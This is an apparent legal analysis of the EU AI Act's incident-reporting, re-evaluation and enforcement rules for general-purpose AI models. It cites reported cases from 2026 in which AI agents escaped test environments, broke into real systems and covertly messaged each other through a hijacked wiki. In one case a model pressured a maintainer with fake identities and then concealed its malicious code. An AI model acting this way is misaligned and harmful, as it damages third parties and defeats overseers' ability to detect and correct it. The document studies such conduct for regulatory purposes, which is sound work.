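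A better argument is that one of the models was probably already on the market. Faegre Drinker (2026) identifies the two models as GPT-5.6 Sol and "a more powerful unreleased model", which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol had been released. Article 2(8) exempts only testing before release, so it would not cover later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Commitment 9 also applies along the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release.

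Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol makes it easier to defend the claim that this incident was reportable. An attack by an unreleased model alone would be a harder case, particularly since, as Andrš notes, an internal-only model had the broadest confirmed role in this incident. Whether the Act covers such a model depends on the rules on internal use, which are unsettled.

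#### When OpenAI knew and when it told the EU

According to Constantin, OpenAI's technical report describes two earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed that models being tested were reaching the open internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents moving around the company's network, and on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI wrote that, in hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

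The late-May escape looks like a near miss, which OpenAI would not have had to report as an incident. It is less clear whether the June alert required a report. The Code counts AI models among possible insider threats, so if the agents' actions already amounted to a serious breach of OpenAI's own systems, the five-day reporting period would have ended on 2 July.

For the attack on Hugging Face, the deadline depends on when OpenAI learned of its models' involvement. Perrigo reports that staff were unaware of the attack for several days. OpenAI disclosed it publicly on 21 July, which was within five days only if the company learned of it on 16 July or later. A public statement does not replace a report to the AI Office.

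Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a corporate blog post". The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported in August that he used the case to urge the AI Office to exercise its powers more actively.

Bastians and Herbosch write that OpenAI also disclosed the events to the AI Office. If it did so before 21 July, Benifei's complaint is fair only as it concerns Parliament and the public. Whether OpenAI met the Code's deadline also depends on when it told the Office, and on whether it sent the report that Measure 9.3 requires or only made informal contact.

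In October, the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had requested information on security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the Office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December.

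### Incidents without clear harm

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages, writing about 18,000 posts over two months. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) dates the incident to May. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that there is no obvious deadline for reporting such misbehaviour. The Code names loss of control as one of four specified systemic risks, but Measure 9.3 sets reporting deadlines only for the damage that may result.

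OpenAI nevertheless filed a report about the wiki. The Commission confirmed this in September but would not say when the report had arrived. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the planned remedies.

The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider must report it. The two cases show how much the threshold leaves to a provider's own judgement, but they do not prove that OpenAI reported selectively, since their facts may differ.

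After the wiki case became public, OpenAI called for industry standards on reporting such events and promised its own disclosure framework. A separate duty to report serious near misses would address the problem more directly. The duty would have to be narrow, because test environments exist partly to provoke bad behaviour, and the AI Office could not read a report on every failed escape. A reasonable rule would require a report whenever a model acts outside its test environment without permission, whether or not it causes harm. That rule would have covered both the wiki case and the late-May escape.

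Even a broader reporting duty would depend on the provider noticing the incident. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the wiki takeover. The Commission has therefore opened other channels. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes a confidential whistleblower tool for people in the industry and a compliance tool for users. According to Yicai, companies that build on a model can also complain if the provider neglects its duties. An employee who disagreed with the decision to continue the evaluation on 27 June could use the whistleblower tool even if the company had no duty to report.

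## What triggers a renewed evaluation after release

A provider decides whether to release a model based on tests of the model at that time and predictions of how people will use it, and both can go out of date. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to evaluate systemic-risk models but doesn't set a schedule for repeating the evaluation. The Code adds several overlapping rules for signatories.

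| What the signatory must do | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter-touch evaluation (Measure 1.2) | Points the signatory sets itself | Set by the signatory |
| Full assessment and updated Model Report (Measure 7.6) | Reasonable grounds to doubt the justification for the model's risks | Before release for a deliberate change, otherwise "a reasonable amount of time" |
| Full assessment and updated Model Report for its most capable models (Measure 7.6) | Passage of time | At least every six months, with three exceptions |
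| Framework assessment (Measure 1.3) | Passage of time, or doubts about the Framework | Every 12 months or sooner |
| New comparison or the assessment work it had skipped (Appendix 2.2) | A safe reference model loses that status | Six months |

The Commission can also order an evaluation of its own at any point in these cycles.

### Lighter-touch evaluations

A lighter-touch evaluation is a quick test, often automated, that does not have to meet the Code's standards for rigour, staffing and outside evaluators. Signatories run these tests from training onwards, at trigger points they describe and justify in their Framework. Samwald and colleagues suggest basing these points on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, affordances or inference compute (the computing power a model uses to answer).

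Suppose the signatory in the hospital example automatically tests its model on 200 planted software flaws. The model exploited 60 of them at release, and under the company's Framework, a score of 80 is a reason to look more closely. The company reruns the test every three months, whenever its number of users doubles, and before it gives the model new tools or more computing power. Four months after release, the company plans to let the model work ten times as long on each request. It reruns the test with the extra time, and the score rises to 92. Although the model's weights haven't changed, the company now has to widen or deepen its assessment, or carry out a full one.

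Such tests reveal only what they were designed to measure. A count of exploited flaws, for example, would not show that a model had begun to attack the wrong targets. A signatory could also set very few trigger points, although the AI Office receives the Framework and can question the justification.

### Grounds for a new full assessment

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the model's risks. Measure 1.2 also requires a full assessment in these cases, though the signatory can reuse earlier work that still fits. The Code gives five examples of such grounds, but others can count.

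**A condition listed in the Model Report comes true.** The signatory in the hospital example might list a published bypass of its safeguards as a condition under which its justification no longer holds. If a researcher then publishes one, the signatory can hardly deny that its justification has failed, because it chose the condition itself.

A renewed evaluation is triggered when the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially, or are going to. The Code mentions further training, additional tools and more inference compute. Some changes are side effects, for instance when a company trains its chat assistant to be warmer and the assistant also starts to agree with users' delusions.

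**People use the model differently.** A signatory might have left mental health off its list of systemic risks because its customers used the model almost entirely for programming. If a companion app with five million users then switches to the model, that reason no longer holds. A full assessment starts with identifying risks, so the signatory has to reconsider mental health even though the model itself hasn't changed.

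**A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one.** The glossary defines a similar model as one that the signatory assumes, from the information it has, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. This can include a competitor's model. A company often knows little about such a model, but it can test its own for the same behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such a test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, after other models had attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that language models simulated the whole scenario so that Astra could not harm anyone. With its cyber filters off, Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

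**The earlier evidence is weaker than it seemed.** Evaluation methods may improve, or new findings may show that a test did not reliably predict a model's behaviour outside it. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from six developers to look for "agentic misalignment", harmful behaviour by AI agents acting on their own. If a search like this finds behaviour that a signatory's tests missed, the signatory has underestimated the model's risk, even though the model is no more dangerous than before.

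### How quickly the signatory must act

When a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the full assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. When something else requires the update, it should finish them within a reasonable time after becoming aware of it. The distinction makes sense because a company controls when it launches a new tool but not when a researcher finds a flaw.

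A provider may become aware of an incident months after it happens. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a third party's real systems during a test in January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the incident. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Under the Code, a provider in this position would have a reasonable time from the discovery in August, rather than from the incident in January.

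A signatory has five business days to send the AI Office the updated report after it is "confirmed", meaning that the signatory has given the approvals its own procedures require. A signatory could therefore approve an update on a Friday, launch the new tool on Monday and send the report the following Friday. The signatory can take up to 15 more business days if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must already contain the justification for accepting the risks.

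The flexible deadline applies only to the report. A signatory still cannot keep offering a model whose risks it no longer considers acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, it may have to restrict or withdraw the model while it investigates.

### Regular reviews

Some updates are due even if nothing has gone wrong. A signatory must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. It does not have to do so if:

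- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report or update;
- it will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

The six-month rule is useful largely because it covers changes too small to require an immediate update. A change in capabilities requires an immediate update only if it is material, but the six-month rule's exception for unchanged models does not mention materiality. A company that makes ten minor improvements, none material by itself, therefore still has to assess their combined effect at six months.

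The six-month rule matters less to companies that release new models quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners in about June 2026, and *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (Constantin, 2026) reports the release of its successors on 1 September. At that pace, a model may no longer be among the company's most capable when its first six-month update would be due. Its successor needs its own assessment, but customers may keep using the older model for years, and only the "materially undermined" test would then require an update.

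Each updated report includes a changelog that explains what changed and why. For example, in a changelog entry of 10 April 2026 in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic (2026) clarified that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. A reader relying on the original wording would have overestimated the evidence for that safeguard.

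#### The Framework assessment

The 12-month review concerns a signatory's methods. Under Measure 1.3, the signatory examines whether its Framework is adequate for its models and for how it expects to develop and release them over the next 12 months. It also checks whether it has followed the Framework, and records any lapses and the reasons for them. If it finds a risk of further lapses, it must plan how to prevent them.

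The 12 months run from the model's release, but the signatory must carry out the review sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework or the signatory's compliance with it. For example, a company might start using AI agents to design its next model, which it did not anticipate when it set its risk tiers. The review can also come early if incidents or near misses suggest that a model's risks are unacceptable.

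#### When a reference model is no longer safe

A company may have released a small model with a reduced assessment because it seemed no riskier than an older "safe reference model". If the older model loses that status, the company has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the work it skipped.

If both models have the same flaw, six months is a long time to wait before updating the smaller model's report. An incident involving the older model can be a ground for updating that report sooner, within a reasonable time, because the glossary expressly counts safe reference models and the models compared with them as similar models.

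### A constructed first year

Suppose a company releases its first systemic-risk model on 1 March 2027.

| Date | Event | What the company must redo | What it may reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Release | Nothing, because this is the first full assessment | Existing research and incident data |
| 12 April | The model gains a web browser and can run code online | Scenarios, risk estimates, and tests of cyber offence, loss of control and safeguards with the new tools | Tests of chemical and biological knowledge without tools; the description of training |
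| 20 May | Near miss at a hospital | Loss-of-control scenarios, tests of propensities and safeguards, and the decision on acceptability | April's results on hacking ability, if they still hold |
| 1 September | Six-month update | Tests affected by small changes to the model or by better methods; the overall judgement | Results from April and June that still fit |
| 1 March 2028 | Framework assessment | The review of the company's methods and its compliance with them | Test results and incident records from the year |

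The work required for the April launch depends on when the company decided on it. If the browser was already on the product plan in February, the first assessment should have covered it and the company can reuse most of the results. If the idea came up in March, the company may need new external evaluations for the affected risks, and the usual 20 business days for these would leave very little time before 12 April.

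On 20 May, a hospital's software supplier asks the model to repair a database. The model finds an administrator's password, logs in to the live system and prepares to delete patient records, but a technician stops it. Nobody is harmed, so the model's provider has a near miss rather than a serious incident to report. It disables the tool for similar customers the next day, then finishes the new assessment and approves the updated report on 18 June. The AI Office must receive the report by 25 June.

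People could disagree about whether four weeks was a reasonable time, but the company can defend it more easily because it had disabled the tool for those customers. It must also consider whether the near miss calls for an early Framework assessment, for instance because none of its trigger points led it to test how the model handles passwords it finds.

In July, the company retrains the model slightly to improve its Greek. The change is too small to require an immediate update, but it probably means the company can't use the exception for unchanged models in September. The Code does not specify whether the June report restarted the six-month period. "At least every six months" is most naturally read as a limit on the gap between updates, which would make the next one due in December. Updating by 1 September would satisfy either reading.

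The next six-month update and the Framework assessment are both due on 1 March 2028. If the company is releasing a more capable model on 20 March, it can skip the update but not the Framework assessment. During the assessment, the company finds that its user numbers doubled in October and that nobody ran the required lighter-touch test. It has to record the lapse, explain it and plan how to prevent another.

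### The AISI test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, UK AISI tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge that required them to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

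In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The test's design contributed to this. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve without going beyond its scope. But the model also went beyond the scope in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

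#### Whether Mythos 5 was on the EU market

Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only by invitation, through Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Selling a model to a few chosen customers can still count as placing it on the market, so Mythos 5 may have been placed on the EU market if any of those customers were in the EU.

The press reports do not establish whether Mythos 5 was supplied commercially in the EU. In mid-June, Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had halted access to Mythos 5 and its sibling Fable 5. Two weeks later, Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) mentioned only American recipients. According to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access by 10 September, three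 months after the release to selected partners and six weeks after the test. But giving a public agency access for testing may not count as commercial supply.

A better argument rests on Fable 5, which iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes as the generally available sibling of Mythos 5, with safety classifiers that Mythos 5 lacks. Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are the same model with different safeguards. If that was also true of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Code treats them as versions of one model, and the release of Fable 5 in the EU would have been enough to trigger the rules on updates.

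Anthropic has signed the Code, so even if neither version was on the EU market in July, the company would have had to consider the finding in a full assessment before releasing either one there.

#### Whether the finding required an update

The clearest ground for a renewed evaluation of Mythos 5 is the near miss. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, people who installed the project could have run that code on their own computers. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Nobody had changed the model, and the test did not show a new commercial use.

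AISI also stressed that the configurations it tested were not commercially available. This may limit what the incident reveals about the product, but less so for Mythos 5 than for most models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the version its partners use "likewise runs without cyber safeguards". However, those partners use it for defensive work, not for an attack exercise that rewards persistence.

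The incident also casts doubt on earlier evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulations for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model seems to know that nothing is real. A signatory that had discounted such behaviour in its Model Report for that reason would need to look at the results again. Other signatories might need to do the same, because the investigation found similar results in other providers' models.

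If the Code's rules on updates applied, the case for updating the Model Report was strong. Anthropic could object that none of this was new, since its August post attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which it says earlier system cards had described. If the Model Report had already allowed for these tendencies, the incident would not necessarily have undermined its justification. But knowing that a model can be reckless does not mean knowing that it will invent people to deceive a stranger, and AISI, which had tested such models regularly, did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity.

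#### What Anthropic did afterwards

AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August. That day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said it was running its own investigation. On 31 August, Anthropic described a new classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, and stricter rules for outside testers. It was still working on similar practices for partners using Mythos 5 and had not yet established how far the models understood that they were acting on the real internet.

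Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the next day. Constantin links their new watermark to the AI Act, which suggests that Anthropic intended to offer at least one of them in the EU. If so, it had to complete a full assessment before release and take the July incident into account, whether the models counted as new or as a deliberate change to the old one. Anthropic cited incidents in cybersecurity evaluations when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk for the new models.

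The detailed investigations by Anthropic and AISI appeared only on 23 October, more than seven weeks after the release. The September assessment therefore needed a safety margin wide enough to cover the questions that Anthropic had called unanswered the day before. An outside check by AISI would have helped, but Anthropic bypassed the institute for this release, for the first time according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

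Later Claude models behaved better in the recreated test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they were more aware of being evaluated. A signatory could use the results as evidence of lower risk only if it could rule out the second explanation.

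Anthropic's public posts do not settle whether it also updated a Model Report for Mythos 5.

### How this differs from substantial modification

The provider of a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A discovery about the system is not a modification. If researchers find that the language model inside a CV-ranking tool marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names, the vendor has to address the problem through its continuing risk management, but the discovery itself does not require a new conformity assessment. But the provider of a systemic-risk model may have to repeat its full assessment because of a discovery alone, as the Mythos 5 case illustrates.

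A vendor shows that a particular product meets set requirements for a stated use, and that finding remains a sensible reference point until the product or its use changes. The provider of a general-purpose model has no stated use to rely on, so it argues from test results and predictions that the risks are acceptable. That argument can fail when someone disproves a prediction.

A vendor can avoid a new conformity assessment for certain changes by describing and assessing them at the outset. A signatory must outline in its Model Report how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, but it must still assess a material change before releasing it, even if the outline included it.

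Responsibility for the new assessment also differs. A retailer that substantially modifies a CV-ranking system becomes its provider and must arrange the assessment. When a companion-app developer puts a general-purpose model to a new use, the model's provider is normally still responsible for reassessing it. The provider has better access to the model but may not know that the app exists.

### Who decides what is material

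The signatory decides whether a finding "materially" undermines its case for keeping a model on the market. It has an obvious incentive to decide that the finding does not, since an update costs money and may lead to restrictions on a profitable product. A decision not to update also gives the AI Office little to examine. The Office can ask for the signatory's records of key decisions, but it has to suspect a problem first.

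The Code also sets no fixed deadlines for the steps that come before reporting. A company can spend weeks deciding whether it has grounds for an update, more weeks on the assessment, and still more on internal approval before the five-day period for sending the report begins. The AI Office could call the total time unreasonable, but it would have no specific limit in the Code to cite.

Some of this freedom is justified. A published bypass might take two days to confirm, while the investigations of Mythos 5 took almost three months from the day AISI discovered the incident. A single deadline would either allow too much time for the bypass or force the company to guess why the model acted as it did. A numerical definition of "material" would also become outdated, as the compute threshold has. If every small change required a new report, safety staff would spend their time documenting models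 whose risks had not changed.

These reasons justify flexibility about when a signatory finishes an assessment, but not about when it tells the AI Office that it has started one. For serious incidents, signatories already send a short initial report within days under the Code and the analysis later. For Model Reports, a signatory could send a similar notice within five business days, stating which finding it is examining, what it has restricted in the meantime and when it expects to finish. If it then concluded that the finding was not material, it would have to tell the Office why.

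## How the AI Office checks and enforces the duties

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to review a provider's conclusions about its model's risks, even after the provider has approved its own Model Report. The Office can demand the provider's evidence, test the model itself and, if necessary, have it taken off the EU market. A provider that follows the Code is better prepared to respond, but the Office does not have to accept its answer.

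### What following the Code proves

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But the Code's objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

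Only a harmonised standard would create a presumption of conformity, but some commentators say the Code creates one. Martino Lena, for example, describes it as an instrument that providers sign "to create a presumption of compliance" with Articles 53 and 55.

The distinction would matter in a dispute. Suppose a signatory carries out every measure in the Code, but its tests miss a dangerous ability that better methods would have found. The Commission could still conclude that the company did not evaluate its model to the state of the art, as Article 55 requires. A signatory that reports a serious cybersecurity breach on the seventh day has missed the Code's five-day deadline, but to fine it, the Commission would have to show that it violated the Act because seven days was an "undue delay".

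### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code in August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code.

| Position | Companies | How they show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | By following the Code |
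| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI | By following the Code for systemic risk, and by other adequate means for transparency and copyright |
| Declined to sign | Meta | By other adequate means for all duties |

xAI announced its partial signature in July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", TechInformed reports, while Meta rejected the whole Code as too restrictive. No Chinese company was on the first list, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list of September 2026.

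The European Commission expects a company that does not sign the Code of Practice to show in other ways that it complies. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and access to their models. However, a non-signatory is not committed to rules such as the six-month update of the Model Report, so the AI Office would have to rely on the Act's much vaguer wording.

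### From a request for information to a recall

Under Article 91, the Commission can request a company's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The signatory in the earlier example released its model because it estimated that its safeguards would hold the success rate of hospital attacks at 15%. The Commission could ask the company for the raw test results, the calculation behind the 15% and the reason it stopped testing when it did.

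Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Office can do this if the provider's information is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The second ground applies only to systemic-risk models, but the Office does not need to suspect a breach. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests, and can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. In the hospital example, the experts might get around the safeguards and measure a success rate of 28%, close to the company's 30% estimate for the model without safeguards.

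Such an investigation might follow an alert from the 60-member scientific panel. The panel can send one to the AI Office under Article 90 when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. A simple majority must approve the alert, which must give reasons and relevant facts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The AI Office then decides whether to act. The European Commission lists Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code's Safety and Security chapter, as members of the panel. They know what the chapter's vaguer passages were meant to achieve, but they are less well placed to judge whether it asks enough of providers.

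If the tests confirm a problem, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures. It can request better safeguards against a systemic risk once its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the evaluation condition applies to safeguards but not to withdrawal, the harsher measure, although a court would expect the Commission to have strong evidence before it removed a model from the market. The provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

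A provider that ignores one of these measures, which the Act calls "requests", risks a fine under Article 101. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum is more than a year's revenue, though any fine must be proportionate.

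To fine a provider, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must first hear its side. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Refusing to answer a request for information and blocking access for an evaluation are separate grounds for a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A provider can therefore be fined for declining to discuss a weak safety argument.

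The AI Office can use these powers even when the provider's own triggers for a renewed evaluation have not been met. If a provider decides that a new finding does not materially undermine its Model Report, the AI Office can ask for its reasoning, test the model and reach the opposite conclusion.

### The first four months

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes supervision in the year before enforcement began as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents providers of general-purpose models, so this is a view from the regulated side.

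On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler infers from them that the Office expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose or pose systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The Office also asked providers of systemic-risk models about Article 55.

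The Commission's Henna Virkkunen described some of the questions in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models and how they monitor use after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. The Commission sent no request to some providers because it had already been in close contact with them.

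The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. OpenAI said in August that it was publishing such summaries, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Euractiv explains that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not replying.

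#### OpenAI and Anthropic

On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks that summer by AI systems that had gone out of control. The attacks included the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. The same day, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, self-improving AI and the monitoring of models. Virkkunen told the panel that the Commission had asked leading providers, among other things, whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

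In November, the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or delay them until January. The Commission confirmed only its requests for information, so no formal proceedings were publicly known to be open.

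Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents at that stage. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This approach is more promising than arguing about whether each break-in was a reportable incident, because Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. But the Commission would still have to show that the duties applied to a model the company never released.

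#### Channels for complaints

The AI Office also relies on others to report problems. Besides the whistleblower tool and the channel for companies that build on a model, it offers a complaint tool that anyone can use to report providers of AI systems under its supervision, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Complaints are not anonymous, as Latvijas Banka points out. Whistleblowers should receive feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Since 2 August, EU law has protected them from retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act. None of the three channels suits an independent researcher well if they find a dangerous flaw in a model, unless the flaw also appears in a system such as the provider's own chat assistant.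 The researcher could still contact the AI Office or a member of the scientific panel, but would have no formal complaint procedure to use.

### OpenAI's account of how it complies

Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), a statement on its compliance. It lists practices that match much of what the Code requires. OpenAI tests models extensively before release, brings in outside experts, publishes system cards and works with American and British government institutes. The company's Preparedness Framework, in place since 2023, sets out how it identifies and manages serious risks, and a newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit legal requirements.

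The newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is also the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code. Its key risk categories are the four that every signatory must assess, so nothing in the list suggests that the Code's open route led OpenAI to add a fifth.

The July statement is a useful description of OpenAI's procedures but weak evidence that they work. It does not mention the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed only ten days earlier. Its cybersecurity section describes how the company supplies advanced models to European defenders. It also omits that staff had let the evaluation continue after the June alarm. The AI Office can ask about such decisions under Article 91.

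### Whether the AI Office can check the answers

Martino Lena cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra as one example of how much providers decide for themselves. When the model refused a dangerous task during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious because it may overstate the danger. But another company could count refusals as failures, and the AI Office would then be comparing two scores that measure different things. Martino Lena proposes that the Office maintain a public taxonomy of such judgement calls, in which each provider would have to classify its own decisions.

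The Future Society, other groups and researchers including Stuart Russell point out in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and evaluation results, and to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

Staffing limits how much the AI Office can verify. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press in July that the Office had 145 employees, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI wants the Office to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. She expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

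The Commission prefers to begin with what the official called "constructive dialogue". This is reasonable because providers know far more about their models than the Office does, and a company that expects a fine will have its lawyers write its answers. The Office can also escalate when dialogue fails, as it did when it found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents insufficient. It has hired Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to support its work on testing models, and is developing its own standards. In October, the European Commission published a report with a detailed checklist for how providers should divide responsibility for risk.

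The Office's legal powers look adequate for most disputes about released models. Its ability to use them is less certain, because a request for information helps only if the Office knows what to ask for, and an evaluation under Article 92 needs testers as good as the company's. Politics may also discourage the Office from using its strongest powers. When the EU fined Google €890 million under a different law, Donald Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

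### Evaluators inside the companies

Having independent evaluators work inside the company is one way to find out what to ask. On 27 November, the AI Office invited experts to a January 2027 online workshop on "embedded evaluation". The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines this as giving qualified outside evaluators "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in the labs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators.

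The evaluators that the Code requires before release mainly test a model, often for about 20 business days. An embedded evaluator might also see training data, incident records and, if the company agrees, models used only internally, which the Act may not cover. Such an evaluator at OpenAI could have learned of the June alarm at the time, rather than from a technical report after the break-in.

Evaluators who spend months among a provider's staff may come to share its assumptions or hope for a job there. The AI Office has asked whether they should rotate and observe a cooling-off period. It has also asked who should assess their qualifications, how to settle disputes about the scope of their work, and on what grounds a provider could redact or delay their findings. The question of redaction matters most for the public, because a provider with a veto could hide the evaluators' findings.

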